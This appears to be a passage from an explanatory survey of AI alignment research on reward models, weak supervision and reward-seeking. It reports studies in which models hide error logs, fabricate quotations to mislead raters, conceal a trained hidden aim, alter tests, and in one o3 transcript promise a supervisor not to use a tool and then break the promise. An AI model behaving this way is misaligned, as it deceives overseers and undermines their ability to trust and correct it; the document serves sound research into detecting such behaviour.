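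The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest.

| Task | Share recovered with plain finetuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
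| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on the conversations without the preference labels |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, although they were trained only to match the supervisors' answers. They did worst at predicting people's preferences, which is what a reward model does and so the task closest to grading. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

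They also point out that unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation, as in the vault. Their students saw limited data but still copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A perfectly accurate student would agree with its supervisor only as often as the supervisor was right, and the real students often agreed noticeably more than that. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the data was over. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels.

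Larger students consistently copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. This seems to count against the argument, since a larger student should recognise more of the errors and so have more chances to follow the supervisor instead of its own knowledge.

But copying requires the student to predict when the supervisor will be wrong, and nothing in a large model's pretraining teaches it how small models make mistakes. In the terms of the vault example, the students had little chance to become good simulators. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic, because future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think.

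### Equally many errors of different kinds

Burns and colleagues simulated several kinds of error to find out what happens when the student can predict the supervisor. In one test, on science questions, the supervisor and student were simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal features. The supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. It ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random to make a set with the same accuracy as the supervisor's, and a student trained on this set became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the predictable supervisor's labels, the student came close to the supervisor's original accuracy because it filtered out the random errors but kept the predictable ones.

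Another group of tests kept the number of label errors the same but changed which questions had them. Some sets of labels had errors on the longest questions, some on the shortest, and some on random ones. One set had them on the questions that the strong model, when properly trained, answered correctly with the most confidence, and another on those where it was least confident. Errors on questions the model confidently gets right are close to recognisable errors. Those on questions where it is unsure are only a rough stand-in for errors the model shares with the labeller, because it can be unsure without holding the labeller's false belief.

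The results varied widely with the kind of error, and Burns and colleagues attribute this mainly to how easily the student could fit each kind. Students quickly learned to answer long questions wrongly, for example. A student can learn such a rule without recognising that the labels are false. In other cases, a student may recognise false labels but be unable to predict which questions the labeller will get wrong. The simulator has an advantage only when the student can both recognise the false labels and predict them.

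In the most extreme test, the researchers made the supervisor's labels trivial to predict. They added a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's opinion, such as "I think this is correct", and asked for the student's own opinion. The students then barely improved on the supervisor. With plain finetuning, the share recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers, which had brought the share to about 80% on the original tasks, now brought it to only 4.6% on average.

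This fits the argument's prediction about behaviour but doesn't show which goal, if any, the students acquired. A student can easily learn to copy a word from the prompt without any idea of a grader. Burns and colleagues also leave out the reinforcement learning that would normally follow and measure success by accuracy alone. A student that gives a wrong label may have predicted its supervisor or learned a slightly wrong version of the task, and its accuracy is the same in both cases.

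One of their measurements does separate a student's answers from its internal representations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained with correct labels on the original model's internal activity was 72% accurate, while finetuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When the researchers first finetuned the model on the weak supervisor's faulty labels and then trained the probe, the probe reached 78%. Training on the faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activity, even though the model's answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's.

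### Why students outdo their supervisors

Later theory has mostly traced the students' success to their failure to copy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) sets out an inequality from earlier work by Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder that vanishes in ideal conditions. If the supervisor's error is 0.30, the misfit 0.15 and ε 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that copies every label has no misfit, so the inequality guarantees no improvement. The paper cautions that analyses of this kind often assume that the student can represent the correct answer, and provide little information about how much a larger student helps.

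*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the finding that students get worse with too much training. Its mathematical bounds, checked in experiments with language models, imply that developers should start with a good supervisor and avoid training the student for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups existing explanations by the advantage they give the student: greater capacity, stronger constraints during training, or early stopping. It then examines whether the student needs any such advantage, using a teacher and a student that can represent exactly the same functions and training the student until it stops changing.

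If students succeed because they fail to fit their supervisor's mistakes, their success gives little reassurance about reinforcement learning, where developers train a model to get as much reward as it can. A model that predicts its grader well and trains for a long time lacks both limits that protected the students.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats copying as the normal outcome of training directly on a weaker model's outputs. It assumes that such training holds a strong student to the weaker model's level and damages abilities the student already has. It instead compares two weak models, one better at the task than the other, and trains the student on the difference between them. The assumption is in tension with the finding that students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the two methods differ too much for it to count as a refutation.

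*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) comes closer to the idea of a recognisable error. It argues that anyone trying to improve weak supervision should check whether the strong model already knows the correct answer. A developer who knew this for each question could set aside the labels the model would recognise as wrong, removing the cases that favour the simulator.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

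Finding out what a model knows is harder once training has taught it to say something else. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created this situation deliberately by finetuning models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. They produced 96 "quirky" models from eight base models and twelve sets of questions.

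Bob's mistakes follow rules that are wrong but somewhat plausible. He says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city. When asked whether someone wrote a certain book, he checks only the author's first name. On addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activity, using only prompts with Alice's name, and tested them on prompts with Bob's. These probes have the same ambiguity as the reporters in the vault. The truth and the model's answer are the same in Alice's prompts, so a probe that fits her labels may track either one. The two can differ in Bob's prompts, so the test shows which one the probe tracks.

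Probes on the networks' middle layers usually tracked the truth. Mallen and colleagues score a probe by how often it ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in score between probes that tracked Bob's answers and probes that tracked the truth. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe that tracked Bob's answers scored 0.53 on this test, and one trained directly on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the difference.

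In layers closer to the output, the probes sometimes followed the model's answer instead of the truth, so researchers who want the truth have to choose the layer carefully. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's.

They also built an alarm that needs no examples of false answers. It learns what the probes' readings normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then measures how unusual each new set of readings is. It ranked Bob's hard questions as more unusual than Alice's hard ones about 95% of the time.

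Probing is one of several ways to elicit a model's knowledge. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that probes can recover correct answers from a model whose output is wrong, but it trains a second persona inside the model to reveal the model's knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. They recovered the word both from the model's outputs and from its internal activity. They call this a proof of concept, and a single hidden word is a much simpler secret than a systematic pattern of errors.

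The quirky models show that training a model on wrong answers need not erase its knowledge of the right ones. A model that keeps this knowledge can recognise a bad label every time it appears, so the pressure to follow the grader can continue throughout training. However, the evidence is limited because the same finetuning also taught the models the correct answers in Alice's prompts, which gave them a reason to keep track of the truth that they would not have if the labels were wrong in every context.

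The quirky models don't show that wrong labels change a model's goals. In some prompts, the question is whether Bob thinks a city is the capital of its region, so a model that gives Bob's opinion is answering accurately. In the others, the model may have learned to apply one rule when Alice's name appears and another when Bob's does. The name also indicated which set of answers to give, whereas a model that follows its grader has to infer what the grader believes.

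## Human raters who see less than the model

A rater as capable as the model can still give wrong rewards if they can't see all of the work. For example, an assistant might run hundreds of commands and return a short log, so the rater has to score the log and guess the rest. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what preference tuning rewards in this situation, which they call partial observability.

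### Scoring by belief

In their model, an agent passes through a sequence of states *s*, and G(*s*) is the true value of the whole sequence to the rater. The agent has access to every state. The rater sees only the observations O(*s*), and several sequences can produce the same observations. The rater therefore forms a belief about what happened and estimates the value by averaging over the possibilities:

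Gₒ(*s*) = Σ B(*s*′ | O(*s*)) × G(*s*′), summed over all sequences *s*′

Here B(*s*′ | O(*s*)) is the probability the rater assigns to *s*′ after seeing the observations. The rater then compares pairs of attempts and usually prefers the one with the higher estimate. Ordinary preference tuning treats these choices as though the rater had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it learns Gₒ instead of G, so it favours the policy with the highest average estimated value, Jₒ, over the policy with the highest average true value, J.

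The rater can err in either direction:

overestimation: E⁺(*s*) = the larger of 0 and Gₒ(*s*) − G(*s*)

underestimation: E⁻(*s*) = the larger of 0 and G(*s*) − Gₒ(*s*)

Averaging these over everything a policy π does gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). Lang and colleagues use the averages to define two failures, each relative to some reference policy:

| Failure | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
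| Deceptive inflation | The rater overestimates more: E⁺(π) > E⁺(reference) | The policy looks better: Jₒ(π) > Jₒ(reference) |
| Overjustification | The rater underestimates less: E⁻(π) < E⁻(reference) | The policy is worse: J(π) < J(reference) |

Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrated both in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. As a child told to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. Or he could carry his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents would see him working, which is overjustification. His parents would correctly conclude that he was cleaning, but the cleaning would take longer and he would keep walking past their television.

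The paper's main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. If a policy π\* is the best but doesn't look the best, and a policy πₒ looks the best but isn't, then πₒ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

The reason is short. For any policy, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

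Jₒ(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Moving from π\* to πₒ raises Jₒ and lowers J, so Jₒ − J grows. Because this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, either E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher Jₒ is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

### An agent that hides an error log

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then choose to install a larger package called CUDA. The driver earns 1 point. Installing CUDA earns another 10 if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also add a few characters to the command to discard any error messages. The rater dislikes this and takes off, say, another point when it hides a failure. A hidden failure therefore scores 1 − 5 − 1 = −5.

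A log that mentions the driver but not CUDA is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped after installing the driver or may have hidden a failed CUDA installation. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure. The rater's estimate for such a log is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. If the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, the rater's average estimate for an agent that hides errors is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.7. The table compares this case with one in which CUDA rarely installs and the rater is very suspicious.

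| Policy | True value (success 50%, suspicion 10%) | Rater's estimate | True value (success 20%, suspicion 90%) | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 | **1.0** | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −1.0 | **−1.0** |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | **5.7** | −1.8 | −1.3 |

Training with the trusting rater favours hiding errors, although showing them is worth half a point more. The rater overestimates the hiding policy by 2.7 points on average and doesn't overestimate the open one, so the hiding policy is a case of deceptive inflation. Showing errors would score higher only if the rater's suspicion exceeded 5/6.

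The suspicious rater causes a different problem, called overjustification. The agent should now stop after installing the driver, but the rater would interpret the lack of further output as a hidden failure. The agent therefore scores best by attempting another installation that will probably fail and leaving the errors visible, to show that it is hiding nothing. This lowers the true value by 2 points.

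Raters misjudge the agent because their beliefs don't follow its behaviour. Lang and colleagues show that a rater who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would estimate its value correctly on average. Such a rater would read every silent log as a failure, knowing that this agent always hides its errors. Real raters don't know the policy, which also keeps changing during training.

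Developers could instead try to correct for the rater's beliefs. Lang and colleagues did this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. In three of four test cases, the correction led to the best policy where ordinary preference tuning had not, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater values each version. With human raters, developers would also have to learn what each one believes, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state.

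### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem doesn't require the agent to know that it is misleading anyone. Emmons told Filan that the definition was deliberately "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes" and covers deception learned by trial and error. An agent might discard error messages by chance, score better and so do it more often. The theorem's agent can see every state, but that doesn't mean it understands what the rater will believe. In this respect it may be like the small models that learned to write "python" because a faulty checker rewarded the word.

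An agent can learn by trial and error to exploit an error it shares with the rater. Suppose one of two installers reports success when it has failed, and neither the agent nor the rater knows this. An agent that tries both will score better with the faulty one, so training will push it towards using it. Shared errors can therefore distort behaviour without rewarding the agent for doing anything it believes is wrong.

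If the agent understands the situation, a hidden failure becomes a recognisable error, because the agent expects a score of 0.4 for an outcome it knows is worth −5. The scores in the table stay the same, but the agent no longer has to find the trick by chance, because it can work out what the rater will see. Training then strengthens that reasoning along with the command, so the agent may look for other things the rater can't check.

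Lang and colleagues also leave out what an agent says about its own work. In their model, observations depend only on the state of the environment, so an agent cannot tell the rater that all went well. But a language model's explanation of its work is often most of what the rater reads.

### An experiment with people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how preference tuning affects people's judgement of such explanations. They used two models with about 7 billion parameters each, small for the time. One answered questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for competition-style problems.

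For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences that users had expressed on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For programming, they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

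They then hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an answer came from the model before or after the training, and both earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
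|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed. The raters spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so the increase isn't due to less effort from them either.

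The trained reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing fabricated evidence. In one case it fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model produced tangled code with fewer helper functions, so raters relied more on tests than on reading the code. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

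These results fit deceptive inflation if the untrained model is the reference policy. When answers are either right or wrong, overestimation means accepting a wrong one, and raters did this more often after training. They also approved more answers overall. However, the raters were limited mostly by time, since they had the passage or the code in front of them.

### Whether the model knew

Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. They did not separately test whether the models knew which answers were wrong. To check the cause, they also trained the models with correct rewards. Accuracy rose, and the models misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the reward errors caused the problem, but it does not show whether they were errors the models could recognise.

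Wen and colleagues' closest evidence about what their models knew comes from a probe. Other researchers had trained a model to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared, and an earlier version of the probe detected that code almost perfectly. On Wen and colleagues' own programming model, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may not have internally represented whether its programs worked, or the probe may have measured the wrong thing. It was trained on a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the assistant was a helpful AI, which is a very different question from whether a program works. A probe trained on statements labelled true or false, like those used on the quirky models, would have been a better test.

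A later examination of the code gives a stronger reason to doubt that the reading model knew. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training program had cut each passage to 482 tokens. In 86–88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each of their models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

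On most questions, then, the reading model probably didn't know which answer was right, so it could neither recognise a rewarded mistake nor share the grader's mistaken belief. The invented quotations are harder to classify, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still be able to tell that it made up its evidence, and nobody checked whether these models could.

This criticism applies less strongly to the programming result. The program had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics concede in their longer account, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF valid?*, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A model that had the full problem could in principle have spotted its own bugs, but it is unknown whether a model of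 this size did.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and its grader, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. They conclude that the missing text explains all the reward hacking they saw there.

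A control run by Chandna and colleagues complicates that conclusion. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or prompts must therefore have mattered too. The original fall in accuracy was also very small, so its absence is weak evidence about whether people would have found the wrong answers more convincing. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human raters.

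Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the specialised reward model to imitate people without time to check a long article. They stood by the word "unintended" but granted that "Intentionality is a spectrum". The critics answered that the paper had presented the set-up as standard practice without explaining these choices. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the answering model's inputs, although that model received part of the text.

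Withholding the passage from the rater is a reasonable way to simulate a hurried one. But if the model doesn't see the passage either, it loses the extra knowledge that would let it recognise the rater's errors. The critics agree that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions. They object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often it happens in ordinary training with paid raters.

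The rerun gave both the model and the grader the information they had lacked. On the reading task, neither team tried the combination that would produce recognisable errors, in which the model sees the whole passage and the grader sees none of it. Even then, the model would lose reward for giving the answer it believed only when the false answer was easier to argue for. That might be fairly common, since Wen and colleagues had paired each right answer with the most popular wrong one.

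## Experiments that change what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to find out after training what a model knew about its grader's mistakes, so some researchers control what the model believes. They convince it that its grader rewards a particular behavior and watch whether it starts behaving that way.

### How invented documents implant a belief

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic document finetuning, which implants a chosen claim in a model by training it on invented documents. The researchers first write several paragraphs about an imaginary world in which the claim is true, such as one where OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks to programs that use double quotation marks. A language model breaks the description into separate facts and expands these into news articles, internal memos, question-and-answer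 threads and academic papers. The researchers then finetune the model under study to predict the text of the documents, as it did with ordinary text in pretraining. Each imaginary world yielded about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens.

The documents describe only what the grader rewards, not how any AI model responds to it. If they described a response, the model that reads them might copy it, and researchers could not tell from the experiment how the model treats reward.

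The documents don't have to look real. The experiments in *Believe It or Not* (2025) started with documents that were inconsistent with the imaginary world, supported the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. Making them consistent and direct strengthened the model's belief much more than making them realistic. The source's apparent credibility made little difference, but replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief somewhat.

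Stating the claim in the prompt would take far less work, but capable models can doubt it. When Højmark and colleagues wrote a prompt in which a grader's preference conflicted with a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user's way. Another model chose the user's side because it thought the real graders would reward that, so its behaviour looked the same as that of a model that cares about the user. Special training can make models more willing to believe facts listed in a prompt, but *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that, under repeated challenge, models abandoned these beliefs more easily than beliefs implanted through documents.

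A model may hold an implanted belief without using it. In early trials by Højmark and colleagues, models answered direct questions about the grader correctly but ignored the information when they wrote code. The researchers then dropped two parts of the standard method that keep implanted facts from coming up in unrelated conversations. This helped, but recall stayed low on some tasks.

### A model taught its grader's flaws

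In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used invented documents to help give a model a secret aim, which four teams of investigators then tried to uncover. The documents described 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish, and to answers about sport that ask which teams the user supports. They give lower scores to health advice that sends someone to a doctor. Marks and colleagues trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and left the other five out of that training.

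All 52 are recognisable errors, because the model has read that reward models favour these behaviours and that people don't want them. If it puts chocolate in a French onion soup, it has the information to tell that the extra reward is undeserved.

The five held-out errors show what the model learned from the other 47. If the question about sports teams is held out, a model that has only picked up 47 habits has no reason to ask it, since asking has never earned a reward, but a model that has learned to do whatever reward models favour will ask it, because it has learned from text that they favour it. Behaviour that training never rewarded is therefore evidence of a general aim. Højmark and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that models generalise in this way, acting on their beliefs about what reward models prefer.

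Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available Meta model, using the same documents. They used 51 of the errors at the training stage, again holding out five, and discarded every training example in which a held-out error was relevant. They trained the model on pairs of answers, one exploiting many errors and one exploiting few, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. The model came to exploit the held-out errors more often, as well as the ones it had trained on.

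Training on the high-scoring answers alone did not have this effect. The model exploited the trained errors more but the held-out ones less than it had after reading the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out error was relevant but the answer did not exploit it. A model that imitates those answers learns not to exploit the error either. When a model is trained on comparisons between two answers, usually neither answer exploits the held-out error, so the model learns from their difference only that exploiting errors is better. If this explanation is right, what a model generalises from a set of rewards depends partly on the training method, not just on which answers score well.

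A harder test used preferences that the model had never seen in training. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which mentioned that reward models like a certain feature, such as bullet points, and then asked about one of the other articles. For comparison, they attributed similar preferences to an academic reviewer or a mathematician. During training, the extent to which the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, favoured the reward model's preferences over the others grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama version showed only a small increase, which could be due to chance. The replication therefore supports generalisation to errors a model has read about at length, but provides little evidence about errors it has only just learned of.

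Sheshadri and colleagues also found an internal feature of the Llama model that was active when the model quoted unnecessary decimals, recommended films or urged users to vote, all of which the documents had listed as ways to please reward models. The same feature was active when the model read the documents. This suggests that one mechanism produces many habits, but the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and nobody tested whether switching it off would stop the habits.

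The bigger limitation is that Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model the aim themselves. To produce the high-scoring answers, they told it that its goal was to maximise the reward model's score, and they wrote the opening of its private plan, in which it adopted that goal. They then removed the instruction and the plan and trained on what remained. The general aim may therefore have come from the instruction that produced the answers rather than from the model's experience of wrong rewards. The experiment shows that a model can have such an aim and extend it to new cases, but not that ordinary training on faulty rewards would produce one.

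It also shows that a model's own account of its aims may be unreliable. One of the 52 errors was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their model to exploit this error by hiding its aim. After that, it almost never admitted the aim, even when the questioner already knew it.

### The grader gap

Højmark and colleagues wanted a measurement that would work on models nobody had deliberately taught to please a grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The grader can be the source of reward in training, whatever scores the model in a test, or whatever monitors it in use. The definition covers a model that wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification, because either motive changes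 its behaviour in the same way.

Implanting a single belief isn't enough to measure whether a model is trying to please its grader. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression, called a comprehension, or with a longer loop. If a model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and starts writing them, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have concluded that users like them too. In early trials, a model built to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that EU law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions.

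The researchers therefore implant two conflicting preferences at once and then repeat the experiment with the preferences exchanged. Let *f* be a feature such as comprehensions, and ¬*f* its alternative. G is the grader and D is another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model reads documents in which the grader prefers *f* and the other authority prefers ¬*f*. A second copy reads the opposite. If R is how often each copy produces *f*, then:

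grader gap = R(G prefers *f*, D prefers ¬*f*) − R(G prefers ¬*f*, D prefers *f*)

Suppose the first copy writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%. The gap is +30 points, so the model leans towards the grader. If the percentages were reversed, the gap would be −30 points and the model would lean towards the other authority. If the model had only a general tendency to write comprehensions, both copies would write them equally often and the gap would be zero.

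Percentages understate changes in behaviour that is very rare or very common, so Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds:

log-odds gap = ln[*R*₁ ÷ (1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂ ÷ (1 − *R*₂)]

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two rates in the first formula. A rise from 1% to 9% multiplies the odds by almost ten, while a rise from 50% to 58% multiplies them by about 1.4, although both are 8 points.

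To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version's gaps favoured the authority it had learned to please. But in three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its role least well, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. Training had still moved the gap towards users. The measurement is therefore better for comparing models than for establishing which authority a single model favours.

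### Four points in one training run

They then applied the measurement to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that taught OpenAI's o3 to solve hard problems, all from before any safety training. The style choices were comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping when one occurs. None of these choices has a right answer, so a preference is unlikely to reflect the model's judgement of quality. With three choices, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of documents, they needed 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint.

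The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on short programming tasks, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main sets.

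The rise might occur because later checkpoints are better at absorbing documents or recalling them while they work. The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat, but this doesn't fully rule out that explanation. If a model had always favoured the grader and had no preference between users and EU law, better recall would widen only the gaps involving the grader. Højmark and colleagues examined recall, the length of the model's reasoning and several other explanations separately, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

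They usually finetuned one copy per condition, so chance could also affect individual results. When they repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the rates differed by no more than 6 points, far less than the gaps of 30 to 60 points they typically found. But the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so the true variation is probably larger.

### A promise to the supervisor

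Following a grader's preference about quotation marks is harmless in itself, so Højmark and colleagues also implanted beliefs about honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished.

The test is a programming task that the model can complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

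| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Believing that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour, even though the documents describing that grader also described a leadership that wanted the task finished. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking on the early checkpoint, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

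In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it gave up, and decided to make the promise and break it, calling this plan "explicit deception". The researchers chose this transcript as a vivid example, so it isn't necessarily typical. But the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one in a second test, where a model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

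These results are closer to the argument about recognisable errors than the coding style results are. The late checkpoint could tell the honest action from the rewarded one and usually took the rewarded one. However, a model might regard a grader that OpenAI built and runs as better evidence of what OpenAI wants than a statement from its leadership, and so take the rewarded action because it thought its developers wanted that. In the transcript, the model called its plan deception, which is evidence against this reading in that one case, but the rates alone can't rule it out.

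### Reward hackers as a check

Reward-seeking and reward hacking often go together, but neither requires the other. A model can hack its reward purely out of habit, and a reward-seeker may do honest work as long as it believes honest work scores best. Still, a model that has learned to cheat in many situations probably has some general idea of what earns reward, so its grader gap should be larger.

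Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models on coding tasks in which they could earn reward by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues tested both models and the originals on the choice between comprehensions and loops. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly.

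The documents never mentioned altered tests, so a narrow habit of altering tests doesn't easily explain why the models also adopted the grader's preferences about lists. Something more general had changed, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused this, because it didn't include a third model trained on the same tasks with tests it could not alter. Any additional reinforcement learning might have widened the gap.

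### Thinking about the grader without being wrongly rewarded

It is also unclear whether recognisable errors caused the rise in o3, because Højmark and colleagues compared different points in one training run and did not vary how often its rewards were wrong. Two of their co-authors, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), had already studied this run for a related behaviour, metagaming, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In their usage, a model metagames when it thinks about how someone might score or monitor it, although this is not part of "the narrative of the scenario". For example, it might speculate about hidden tests that nobody has mentioned while fixing a bug. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge that their character doesn't have.

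Metagaming became more common as o3's training went on, in tests of both alignment and ability. It also increased on a task where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and it searched its files more often for a grader. Its behaviour did not always get worse, though. In a survey where the model could give a safety board false answers about its wish for power, it reasoned more and more about what the test rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

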